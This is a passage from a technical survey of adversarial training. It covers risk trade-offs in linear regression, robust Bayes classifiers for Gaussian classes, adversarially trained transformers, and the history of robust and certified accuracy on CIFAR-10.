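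The trade-off at small budgets comes from the noise. Without noise (σ = 0), the true parameter makes no errors on unaltered inputs. According to the risk formulas, it also has the lowest adversarial risk for every budget below √(2/π), or about 0.80. With any noise, shrinking θ₀ by a small amount lowers the adversarial risk, because the increase in standard risk is at first much smaller than the reduction in the perturbation's effect.

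### The theorem

Let θ̂^ε be the model that adversarial training produces with training budget ε, and let θ^λ be the frontier model with weight λ for a fixed test budget. Theorem 3.5 of Javanmard and colleagues states that for every λ ≥ 0 there is a training budget ε, which depends on σ, V, the test budget and λ, such that

$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty}\,\lim_{n\to\infty}\text{SR}(\hat\theta^{\varepsilon})=\lim_{p\to\infty}\text{SR}(\theta^{\lambda}),\qquad \lim_{\delta\to\infty}\,\lim_{n\to\infty}\text{AR}(\hat\theta^{\varepsilon})=\lim_{p\to\infty}\text{AR}(\theta^{\lambda})$$

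The order of the limits matters. First, n and p grow without bound while n/p stays near δ. Then δ tends to infinity, so the number of training examples per parameter grows too. The theorem does not guarantee optimality at any fixed δ.

The test budget is fixed, and the learner moves along the frontier by changing the training budget.

### Why the trained models lie on the frontier

Javanmard and colleagues prove the theorem by taking the limit of their formulas for finite δ. A shorter argument, different from their proof, also explains the result. With unlimited data, the training loss at budget ε is the adversarial risk at budget ε. That risk depends on θ only through the standard risk and the norm ‖θ‖, and it increases with each of them. A trained model must therefore have the lowest standard risk possible for its norm, as every frontier model does. Both kinds of model lie on the straight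 segment from zero to θ₀. The training budget determines only how far along the segment the model ends up, since a larger budget penalizes the norm more heavily.

Some training budget also reaches each point on the segment. The model cθ₀ minimises the adversarial risk at budget ε if the slope along the segment is zero there, which means

$$c\,\varepsilon^2+\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left(\frac{s}{V}-\frac{c(1-c)V}{s}\right)\varepsilon-(1-c)=0,\qquad s=\sqrt{\text{SR}(c\theta_0)}$$

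For any c strictly between 0 and 1, the coefficient of ε² is positive and the constant term is negative, so this quadratic has exactly one positive solution. In the worked example, the solution for the model with the lowest adversarial risk is 0.5, the same as the test budget. For c = 0.74, it is about 0.29, so someone who weights the two risks equally and expects attacks of size 0.5 should train against attacks of size about 0.29.

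The published proof's own formula for the matching budget appears to contain a minor error. For the model with the lowest adversarial risk in this example, it gives about 0.42 instead of 0.5. The theorem claims only that a suitable budget exists, so it still holds.

The single-path argument also works for correlated features and other attack norms. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) gives the same formula for the adversarial risk when the features are Gaussian with any covariance and the attacker uses any norm, with the dual norm in place of ‖θ‖. Trained models and frontier models must still have the lowest standard risk for their length, measured in the dual norm, but the path is generally no longer straight. For example, if the features have unequal variances and the attacker uses the ℓ2 norm, the most robust model is a ridge estimator, which shrinks the weights most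 in the directions where the data vary least.

They also found that a simple rule, penalising the squared dual norm with weight ε², comes within a constant factor of the lowest adversarial risk. In the worked example, the rule gives c = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and an adversarial risk of 1.85, about 5% above the minimum.

### Results with limited data

When δ is finite, the trained model differs from θ₀ in direction as well as length, and no choice of training budget removes the error in direction. Javanmard and colleagues calculated the curves of standard and adversarial risk for several values of δ, using the same σ, V and test budget as the worked example. The curves fall short of the frontier and approach it as δ grows. Models they trained by gradient descent with p = 1,000 came close to the predicted values.

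Adversarial training can even lower the standard risk when data are scarce. For δ above 1, ordinary least squares has a standard risk of S = σ²δ/(δ − 1). Javanmard and colleagues showed that a small training budget ε changes this to

$$\text{SR}(\hat\theta^{\varepsilon})\approx S-\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}}\;\frac{S^{3/2}}{\sqrt{(\delta-1)\left(\sigma^2+(\delta-1)V^2\right)}}$$

With σ = V = 1 and two training examples per parameter, ordinary training has a standard risk of 2, twice the noise level. As the training budget increases from zero, this risk initially falls at a rate of 3.2 per unit of budget, so a budget of 0.01 lowers it by about 0.03. With ten examples per parameter, the standard risk starts at 1.11, initially falls at a rate of only 0.2, and begins to rise once the training budget passes about 0.15.

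This happens because the penalty on long vectors makes the fitted model less sensitive to noise in the training labels but also pulls it away from θ₀. The first effect matters more when there are few examples, and the second when there are many. Tsipras and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in neural networks, where adversarial training improved standard accuracy only when there were few training examples.

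When δ is below 1, there are more parameters than training examples, and many parameter vectors fit the training labels perfectly, noise included. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training with a small enough budget returns the one with the smallest dual norm. The model fits the noise exactly until the budget exceeds a threshold, which they calculate from the training data. In the large-problem limit of Javanmard and colleagues, the standard risk falls as the training budget rises from small to moderate values, most steeply when δ is close to 1.

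The standard risk shows double descent, rising to a peak and then falling as p/n grows. With ordinary training, the peak is at p = n, where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training label. The peak stays near p = n for small training budgets and moves to larger p/n as the budget grows. The lowest risk in this linear model still occurs to the left of the peak, where examples outnumber parameters.

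Linear regression is a limited guide to the effect of model size, because adding a parameter also adds a dimension to the input. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) separated model size from input dimension by using a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. The labels still come from a linear rule plus noise. The largest networks had the lowest error without an attacker, but adversarially trained networks often did worse under attack as they grew larger. In tests with three training examples per input dimension, a true parameter of length 1 and a budget of at least 1, trained networks of every size had a higher adversarial risk than a model that always predicts zero.

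This comparison is harsh, since a budget of 1 is near the threshold at which predicting zero becomes optimal in the linear problem. For the noise variance of 0.5 used in some of the tests, this threshold is 1.02. But training made the networks worse than the zero prediction, because they had too little data to find the best linear rule.

### How the proof handles random training data

The risk formulas are enough to find the frontier, but predicting the result of training on a finite dataset is harder because the fitted model depends on all n × p random feature values at once. Javanmard and colleagues used the Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem, which extends an inequality Gordon published in 1988. The argument has three main steps.

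1. Start from the closed form for the attacked loss. Treat the n training errors as separate variables, and use a vector of multipliers u to tie them to θ. The result is a min-max problem in which the training inputs X appear only in the term u·Xz, where z is (θ − θ₀)/√p.
2. Replace that term with ‖z‖ g·u + ‖u‖ h·z, where g and h are independent vectors of standard normal numbers, with n and p entries. The theorem guarantees that the solutions of the two problems have the same length ‖z‖ in the limit.
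3. Optimise over the directions of the vectors. What is left depends on their lengths and on averages that settle down to constants as n and p grow. This gives a min-max problem in just five numbers.

With p = 1,000 and n = 2,000, the second step replaces two million random numbers with 3,000. The five-number problem has a unique solution, in which one number is the limit of ‖θ̂^ε − θ₀‖/√p and the other four determine the limit of ‖θ̂^ε‖/√p. Substituting both limits into the risk formulas gives the standard and adversarial risk of the trained model.

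The replacement in the second step requires the training inputs to be Gaussian and the problem to be convex in z and concave in u. The convexity follows from the closed form for the attacked loss.

### Which assumptions fail for image classifiers

Most of the theorem's assumptions fail for neural networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Assumption | What it does in the proof | CIFAR-10 networks |
|---|---|---|
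| Independent normal features with equal variance | Makes the test errors normal and the frontier a straight segment | Fails: pixels are bounded, and neighbouring pixels have similar values |
| A linear rule generates the labels, and the model is linear | Gives the inner maximum in closed form | Fails: labels are classes, and networks are nonlinear |
| Squared error | Gives exact formulas for both risks | Fails: training uses cross-entropy, and robust accuracy counts mistakes |
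| An attacker limited in the ℓ2 norm | Makes the cost of an attack depend on ‖θ‖ | Usually fails: the standard budget is in the ℓ∞ norm |
| Training finds the exact minimum | Makes the trained model the solution of the min-max problem | No guarantee, since the loss is not convex |
| Far more examples than parameters | Removes the error in the direction of θ | Usually fails: large networks have more parameters than the 50,000 training images |

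The attack norm and the equal variances matter least, since Dohmatob and Scetbon's formula covers other norms and unequal variances. The squared error is a more serious difference, because a small shift in a prediction changes the squared error only a little but can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Javanmard and colleagues point out that for some high-dimensional data, including isotropic Gaussian inputs, small ℓ2 attacks push the error of any classifier towards 100% as the dimension grows. This does not happen to the risk in their regression problem.

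Finding the exact minimum can be difficult even for a linear model. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed stochastic gradient descent that uses each training example once, with Gaussian inputs of any covariance. In ordinary least squares without noise, a small enough constant learning rate brings the model steadily closer to the best solution. Sabelli showed that no constant learning rate guarantees this for adversarial least squares. If training converges, it reaches a ridge regression solution whose penalty strength depends on the learning rate. This solution agrees with the earlier theory of the most robust linear model only as the learning rate shrinks towards zero.

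## Reaching the lowest possible robust error in Gaussian classification

For two Gaussian classes, the robust Bayes error has an exact formula, and a linear classifier attains it. Adversarial training finds that classifier given unlimited data. With a limited training set, it can fall short of the optimum, and against an ℓ2 attacker it sometimes returns the same classifier as ordinary training.

### The robust Bayes classifier

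The labels +1 and −1 are equally likely, and an input x with label y comes from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The attacker can add any perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε. We assume that ε is smaller than ‖μ‖, because otherwise the attacker could move both classes onto the same distribution, and no classifier would do better than random guessing.

A linear classifier with weight vector h predicts the sign of h·x. The worst perturbation lowers y(h·x) by ε‖h‖. Before the attack, y(h·x) is normal with mean μ·h and variance hᵀΣh, so

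$$\text{robust error}(h)=\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu\cdot h-\varepsilon\|h\|}{\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma h}}\right)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Without an attacker, the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ and the error is Φ(−√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)). No classifier of any kind has a lower error, because this one picks the more probable label at every input.

A simple attack gives a lower bound for all classifiers, including nonlinear ones. Suppose the attacker moves every input of class +1 by −z and every input of class −1 by +z, for some fixed z of length at most ε. The perturbed data are again two Gaussian classes, now with means ±(μ − z), so every classifier has a robust error of at least

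$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)}\right)$$

The bound is tightest when z makes the expression under the root as small as possible. At that point z uses the whole budget and is a positive multiple of Σ⁻¹(μ − z). Writing h for Σ⁻¹(μ − z) and τ for the multiple gives z = τh and μ = Σh + τh. Therefore

$$h=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad \tau\left\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\right\|=\varepsilon$$

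The left side of the second equation rises steadily from 0 towards ‖μ‖ as τ grows, so exactly one τ satisfies it.

The linear classifier with these weights attains the bound. Its worst perturbation has length ε and points along h, so it is the same shift z = τh. The numerator in the robust error formula becomes h·(μ − τh) = hᵀΣh, which gives a robust error of Φ(−√(hᵀΣh)). The lower bound has the same value, since (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) is also hᵀΣh, so even a neural network with unlimited data could not achieve a lower robust error.

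*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) first proved that linear classifiers are optimal here, as a special case of a theorem about arbitrary data. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restated the result in a simpler form that covers any attack norm. The weights are still Σ⁻¹(μ − z), with z bounded in the attacker's norm. The direct proof above for ℓ2 attacks follows *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026).

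### A worked example with two features

Suppose μ = (2, 0.2), the features are uncorrelated with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and the attacker has a budget of 0.2. Each feature's mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the two features are equally informative without an attacker. But the attacker can cancel the second feature's mean completely and only a tenth of the first's.

Solving the equation for τ gives 0.056. The table compares the ordinary Bayes classifier, the robust one and two classifiers that use a single feature.

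| Classifier | Weights | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | (2, 20) | 0.23% | 8.0% |
| Robust Bayes | (1.89, 3.03) | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| First feature only | (1, 0) | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Second feature only | (0, 1) | 2.3% | 50% |

The second feature's weight is ten times the first's in the ordinary classifier and 1.6 times in the robust one. Since the features have different scales, multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, the two features have equal influence in the ordinary classifier, while the second has about a sixth of the first's influence in the robust one.

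The change occurs because the formula for h adds τ to every variance, which raises the first from 1 to 1.056 and the second from 0.01 to 0.066. The robust classifier is therefore the one that would be best without an attacker if every feature had extra noise of variance τ. This penalises features that are reliable only because their variance is small.

The second feature is still worth using. The attacker's best shift is (0.106, 0.170), which cancels 85% of the second feature's mean and leaves less of the budget for the first. Ignoring the second feature would let the attacker use the whole budget on the first and raise the robust error from 2.8% to 3.6%.

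### When the most robust classifier is also the most accurate

Increasing robustness reduces accuracy in this example because the features have different variances. If the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ is a multiple of μ for every τ, so one classifier is optimal at every budget below ‖μ‖. Bhagoji and colleagues showed more generally that this happens when the attacker's norm has the same shape as the data distribution.

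An ℓ∞ attacker creates a mismatch even when the variances are equal. For uncorrelated features of variance 1, the optimal attack reduces every mean by ε, or to zero if the mean is smaller than ε. The robust Bayes classifier uses the reduced means as weights, so it ignores every feature whose mean is below ε. Adversarial training discarded the weak features in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues for a similar reason. In the worked example, an ℓ2 attacker with a budget below ‖μ‖ reduces the weights but never to zero.

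Dan and colleagues use two problems to show how much the ℓ∞ norm can matter. Both have d features of variance 1, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 6/√d. In the first problem, every feature has mean 6/√d. In the second, one feature has mean 6 and the rest have mean 0. Both mean vectors μ have ℓ2 length 6, so without an attacker both problems have an error of about one in a billion. Under attack, the first problem has a robust Bayes error of 50%, because the attacker can cancel every mean. In the second, the attacker can only reduce the mean of 6 by 6/√d, which is 0.06 when d = 10,000, so the error is still about one in a billion.

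### What adversarial training finds with unlimited data

The formula for h uses μ and Σ, which a learner doesn't know. Adversarial training of a linear classifier minimises the average loss on the worst-case margin, y(θ·x) − ε‖θ‖. For Gaussian classes this margin is normally distributed, with mean μ·θ − ε‖θ‖ and variance θᵀΣθ. If the loss is convex and decreasing, like the logistic loss, its average falls as the mean margin rises and grows with the variance.

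The trained model must therefore have the largest possible mean margin for its variance. Scaling θ by a positive number scales the mean and the standard deviation of the margin equally, so the best direction has the highest ratio of mean to standard deviation. That ratio also determines robust error, so in the population limit, adversarial training with the test budget returns a positive multiple of h, the robust Bayes classifier. Ordinary training returns a multiple of Σ⁻¹μ.

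Unlike in Li and Telgarsky's two-point example, the logistic loss leads to the right classifier here, because every linear model's margins are normal.

### One transformer for many Gaussian tasks

Kumano extended the result from a single classifier to a model that handles many tasks. A transformer is a neural network that uses attention layers to combine information across a sequence of items. For in-context learning, the sequence contains labelled examples of a new task, called demonstrations, followed by an unlabelled query. The network must infer the task from the demonstrations without any change to its parameters. Kumano's proofs use linear transformers, which omit the softmax function used in standard attention.

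Each task is a two-class Gaussian problem with the same μ and Σ, but rotated at random. Training uses T tasks with N demonstrations each. The attacker perturbs only the query, within an ℓ2 budget, and the demonstrations stay clean. Adversarial pretraining minimises the average loss on the perturbed queries. For every rotation, including those absent from training, Kumano proved that

$$\text{robust error}-\text{robust Bayes error}\ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

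The symbol ≲ means that, with any chosen probability below 1, the excess is at most a constant times the right side. The constant may depend on the dimension, the depth, the budget, μ and Σ, so we cannot tell from the bound how many tasks are enough. The bound approaches zero only if both T and N grow.

Even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, ordinary pretraining leaves robust error above the lowest possible value by a positive constant if μ has components along at least two directions in which Σ has different variances. In the two-feature example, the ordinary model learns the ordinary Bayes classifier, so its excess robust error is 8.0% − 2.8%, or about 5.2 percentage points.

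The theorem for adversarial pretraining relies on several assumptions:

- All tasks share μ and Σ, so a new task differs from the training tasks only by a rotation.
- The budget is smaller than ‖μ‖.
- The loss is smooth, decreasing and strictly convex, with bounded first and second derivatives.
- Training finds a global minimiser of the average loss among parameters within a fixed size limit.
- The number of layers is at least r, the number of distinct variances in Σ along which μ has a component.

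The depth condition arises because the network must construct (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ from the demonstrations. Their average gives μ, and each further layer lets the network multiply by the covariance again. The optimal weights are a combination of μ, Σμ, …, Σʳ⁻¹μ, and no shorter list of this kind is enough. In the two-feature example, r = 2 and the robust Bayes weights are 15.31μ − 14.37Σμ. A depth of r is sufficient but not always necessary, because stacked layers can also produce higher powers of the covariance.

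The assumption that training reaches the global minimiser is the hardest to justify, because the training loss of a multilayer network is not convex. Kumano removed this assumption in one special case, with two layers, r at most 2 and training of only the final layer's key–query matrix. This matrix determines how strongly items attend to one another. In this case, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) leads to robust errors that converge to the robust Bayes error.

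### Tests on synthetic data and images

Kumano tested the theory with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8 on data with d = 100 coordinates, of which only r = 10 carried information about the label. Those ten had means from 0.1 to 1 and variances from 0.01 to 10. With 40,000 tasks and 100,000 demonstrations per task, an adversarially trained ten-layer model essentially reached the robust Bayes error, and a two-layer model came close. A ten-layer model with ordinary training remained far from it.

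A smaller experiment used 1,000 tasks. The table gives the average accuracy of ten-layer models over five runs. The last row comes from applying the formulas for h and τ to Kumano's distribution.

| Demonstrations per task | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
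| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |
| Bayes classifier for each objective | 99.3% | 5.4% | 94.3% | 77.8% |

With 1,000 demonstrations, the adversarially trained models are within about 0.3 percentage points of the robust Bayes classifier on both measures. The ordinary models lose robust accuracy as their clean accuracy improves from the first row to the second. They are approaching a classifier that relies heavily on low-variance coordinates and has a robust accuracy of only 5.4%.

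These experiments made training easier in two ways. Each layer had only four trainable numbers, chosen to respect the rotational symmetry of the tasks. The score is also linear in the query, so Kumano could compute the worst perturbation exactly instead of searching for it with PGD. The close match therefore doesn't show that an unrestricted transformer would find the same solution.

For images, Kumano trained six-layer transformers with standard softmax attention. Each task was to distinguish two classes of images, given 50 demonstrations of each, and the test classes did not appear in training. The networks received each image compressed to 512 numbers, and the attacker perturbed those numbers, not the pixels. The ℓ2 budget was 0.1 × √512, or about 2.3.

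| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training more than doubles robust accuracy on Caltech-256 and nearly doubles it on Tiny ImageNet, so some robustness carries over to new classes. These results do not show that adversarial training is optimal on these tasks, because their robust Bayes error is unknown and the Gaussian theorem does not cover them.

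### Training sets that grow with the dimension

Dan and colleagues showed that a method without adversarial training can also reach the robust Bayes error. They estimate μ and Σ from clean data, calculate the attacker's best shift z for those estimates, and use the resulting weights. With n examples and d features, the method's excess robust error is of order d/n, and they proved that no estimator can achieve a faster rate. The excess vanishes if n grows faster than d, but the guarantee still allows some excess when the two grow in proportion.

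Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, studied that case. They let n and d grow while n/d approaches a constant δ, and used the Gaussian minimax theorem from the regression proof to calculate the standard and robust accuracy of adversarially trained linear classifiers. For uncorrelated features of variance 1 and an ℓ2 attacker, both accuracies depend on the model only through ρ, the cosine of the angle between its weights and μ:

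$$\text{standard accuracy}=\Phi\left(\rho\|\mu\|\right),\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\Phi\left(\rho\|\mu\|-\varepsilon\right)$$

Both measures are optimal at ρ = 1. As in regression, a finite δ leaves an error in direction, so the trained model does not reach the optimum on either.

Training behaves differently depending on whether some linear classifier can label every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found a sharp threshold for δ, the number of training examples per feature. Such a classifier almost certainly exists when δ is below the threshold and almost certainly doesn't when δ is above it. For ‖μ‖ = 1, their formula gives a threshold of about 3.7 without an attacker and about 1.5 with an attack budget of 0.5.

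Below the threshold, gradient descent converges to the direction that gives the largest minimum margin over the training set. For weights of length 1, an ℓ2 attacker lowers every example's margin by the same amount ε, so the best direction stays the same. Adversarial training therefore returns the same classifier as ordinary training, whatever the covariance. In the two-feature example, if the training set is small enough to be separable under attack, adversarial training does not reduce the second feature's relative weight.

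Above the threshold, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that larger training budgets improved standard accuracy. The penalty ε‖θ‖ shrinks the weights, and the loss is almost linear when the weights are close to zero. The model's direction then approaches the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, which is a simple estimate of μ. With two examples per feature and ‖μ‖ = 1, this average has ρ = 0.82 and a standard accuracy of 79.3%, while the optimum is 84.1%. At a test budget of 0.5, its robust accuracy is 62.4%, while the optimum is 69.1%.

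For an ℓ∞ attacker, however, increasing the budget lowers standard accuracy while the training set is robustly separable, then raises it, and finally lowers it again. The budget at which the last decline begins depends on δ.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi left open what the best possible trade-off between standard and robust accuracy is at a fixed δ, and whether any form of adversarial training achieves it for attackers of every strength. Their formulas describe what adversarial training does, but do not show whether another method could do better with the same data.

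### Unequal class sizes and a third class

In the examples so far, the two classes are equally common. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found the robust Bayes classifier for unequal classes, with uncorrelated features of variance 1 and an ℓ2 attacker. If class +1 has probability π, the classifier predicts +1 when

$$x\cdot\mu\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\right)>\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

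This is the ordinary Bayes rule for classes whose means have each moved ε towards the other. When the classes are equally likely, the right side is zero and the attack budget doesn't affect the boundary. Otherwise, the attack moves the boundary towards the rarer class.

When π = 0.2, ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the ordinary Bayes boundary is at 0.69 along μ and the robust one is at 1.39.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
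|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Robust Bayes | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always predict the common class | 20% | 20% |

Under attack, the ordinary classifier does slightly worse than one that ignores the input. The robust classifier has the lowest possible robust error, but under attack it mislabels 81% of the rare class and 3% of the common one.

Their proof that linear rules are optimal is geometric.

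1. Take any classifier and the region that it labels −1. Replace this region with a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary, perpendicular to μ and with the same probability under class +1. Among regions of equal Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when its boundary expands by ε, so the attacker gains no advantage.
2. Replace the region labelled +1 in the same way, matching its probability under class −1.
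3. Show that the two half-spaces together cover the whole space. Shrink them until they meet at a single boundary, which can only reduce the errors.

The resulting linear classifier has standard and robust errors no higher than those of the original classifier. Moving its boundary therefore traces the entire Pareto frontier between the two errors.

With three classes, the most robust classifier may never predict one of them. Suppose three equally common classes have means −1, 0 and 1 on a line and a standard deviation of 1. Without an attack, the best classifier uses all three labels and has an error of 41.1%. With an attack budget of 0.4, a classifier that keeps the middle class does best with boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5, which give a robust error of 61.4%. A classifier that predicts only the outer classes gets every example of the middle class wrong, but its robust error is 51.6%.

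The attacker can push any input out of a middle region narrower than 2ε, so the region must be wider than that to be useful. A small change in the class sizes can make the best classifier switch from a wide middle region to none.

Dobriban and colleagues proved which classifier is best among those that divide the line into three ordered intervals, one of which may be empty. They conjectured that no other classifier does better, but proved this only when the middle class is rare enough. They do not expect classifiers of this form to be optimal if the three means do not lie on a line.

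## Robust accuracy achieved on CIFAR-10

In the Gaussian models, we can compare a trained classifier's robust error with the lowest possible value. Nobody knows that value for CIFAR-10, so researchers compare new models with earlier ones. The best robust accuracy on the leaderboard at the 8/255 budget has risen from 44.04% to 73.71%. Much of the rise depends on additional training images. The best leaderboard model trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images reaches 58.09%.

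### The leaderboard record

Mądry and colleagues reported the first robust accuracy in the table, and Zhang, Carmon, Gowal, Wang, Peng and Bartoldson, with their co-authors, each raised it in turn. The table lists each paper by its first author and gives its result on the RobustBench leaderboard as of 2 April 2026. In a network name such as WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a standard network.

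| Model | Year | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Network | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | WideResNet-34-10 | Adversarial training with PGD |
| Zhang | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | WideResNet-34-10 | New loss (TRADES) |
| Carmon | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | WideResNet-28-10 | Extra unlabelled images |
| Gowal | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | Larger network, changes to training |
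| Wang | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images |
| Peng | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | Modified architecture |
| Bartoldson | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images, larger network |

TRADES minimizes the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's output. Robust accuracy rose nine points on the same architecture, but the new loss may not explain the whole gain. Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% with the original loss by using a wider network and stopping training before it overfitted. The TRADES entry also uses a slightly smaller budget, about 7.9/255.

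In Gowal and colleagues' entries, extra images raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 65.87%. Network size mattered less, as the smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 62.76% with extra images, about three points below the larger network.

Later groups used synthetic images from generative models, and both the quality and the number of these images affected robust accuracy. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with 100 million synthetic images and reached 66.10%. Wang and colleagues used the same architecture with half as many images from a better generator and reached 70.69%.

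Peng and colleagues' gain of 0.38 points amounts to 38 of the 10,000 test images. On a test set of this size, the standard error of a single robust accuracy near 71% is about 0.45 points, so a difference this small is weak evidence about which architecture is better.

### Results above 73.71%

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports a robust accuracy of 74.97% and a standard accuracy of 95.76% for a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines them with attention layers. The paper's results table lists the same model's robust accuracy as 74.94%. The researchers ran AutoAttack themselves, and the model was not on the leaderboard in April 2026.

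Their network has 302 million parameters and was trained using 50 million synthetic images. It reached 72.17% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs and about 75% after 10,000, where an epoch is 50,000 images. Synthetic images were essential. In a test with a smaller transformer, training on real CIFAR-10 images alone gave 56.85% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 73.77% for a mixture with 90% synthetic images and 73.56% for synthetic images alone.

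The leaderboard also contains one AutoAttack figure above 73.71%, a robust accuracy of 75.28% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network with MeanSparse added. MeanSparse modifies a network after training by replacing internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations. An attack better suited to MeanSparse has since lowered the figure to 73.10%. It ran the modified network as usual but replaced the MeanSparse step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

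The same thing happened when MeanSparse modified Peng and colleagues' network. In a third example, another group added a neural ODE block (a layer that solves a differential equation) to a network by Rebuffi and colleagues. Perturbations computed on the original network transferred to the modified one.

| Addition | Original network | Original accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy with addition | Best known accuracy with addition |
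|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | Bartoldson | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | Peng | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | Rebuffi | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases, the best known accuracy is lower than the original network's, so no evidence remains that the addition helped. RobustBench ranks models by this lower figure.

Evaluating on fewer images can also change the result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a fixed quarter of the test set to save computation, and its robust accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

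### The cost in standard accuracy

*VanillaBench* (July 2026) compares robust models with "vanilla" models, which had no adversarial training. The best vanilla model on CIFAR-10 has a standard accuracy of 99.50%. The 98 robust models have an average standard accuracy of 87.49%, which is 12.01 points lower. The ten most robust models average 93.65%.

Part of this gap exists because the best vanilla models use different architectures. When *VanillaBench* matched 96 of the robust models with vanilla networks of the same or similar architecture, the average gap shrank to 7.59 points. Only 41 of those matches are exact, and even then the gap depends on which vanilla accuracy is used. For WideResNet-28-10, *VanillaBench* uses a published accuracy of 96.0%, while the vanilla copy on RobustBench has 94.78%. Wang and colleagues' robust version has 92.44%, so the gap is either 3.6 or 2.3 points. It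 might be larger if the vanilla network had also trained on millions of synthetic images.

Among the robust models that *VanillaBench* covers, a combination of a robust and a non-robust network comes closest to the best vanilla model in standard accuracy. It reaches 95.23%, which is 4.27 points lower, and its robust accuracy is 68.06%. The transformer of Wu and colleagues, which *VanillaBench* does not cover, would have a gap of 3.74 points.

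The maximum robust accuracy is 75.28% in *VanillaBench* and 73.71% in RobustBench. They differ because *VanillaBench* uses the AutoAttack column and leaves out the later corrections. A figure caption in *VanillaBench* gives a range of 27–64% for CIFAR-10, which must be an error because the paper's text lists the model with 75.28%.

### Certified accuracy

None of the top results comes with a proof of robustness. Certified accuracy counts only the test images on which a program can prove the network robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains that adversarially trained networks are usually hard to certify. PGD finds a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but a proof needs an upper bound.

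Certified training minimises such an upper bound. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a simple way to compute one. It calculates a range of possible values for each unit in the network, layer by layer. These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two hidden units both equal x, and the score is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The score is always 0.1, but IBP treats the units as if they could vary independently and gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3, so it cannot prove that the score stays positive. Training on the IBP bound favours networks with narrower ranges, but it usually lowers standard accuracy.

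The RobustBench entry with 32.24% certified accuracy dates from 2020. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists newer results at the same budget.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 52.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| TAPS | 49.1% | 34.8% | 34.6% |

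SABR and TAPS combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks. The last two columns give each network's true robust accuracy to within 0.4 points. Certification requires giving up much less accuracy at a budget of 2/255, where the best network in the same comparison has a certified accuracy of 62.7% and a standard accuracy of 79.8%.

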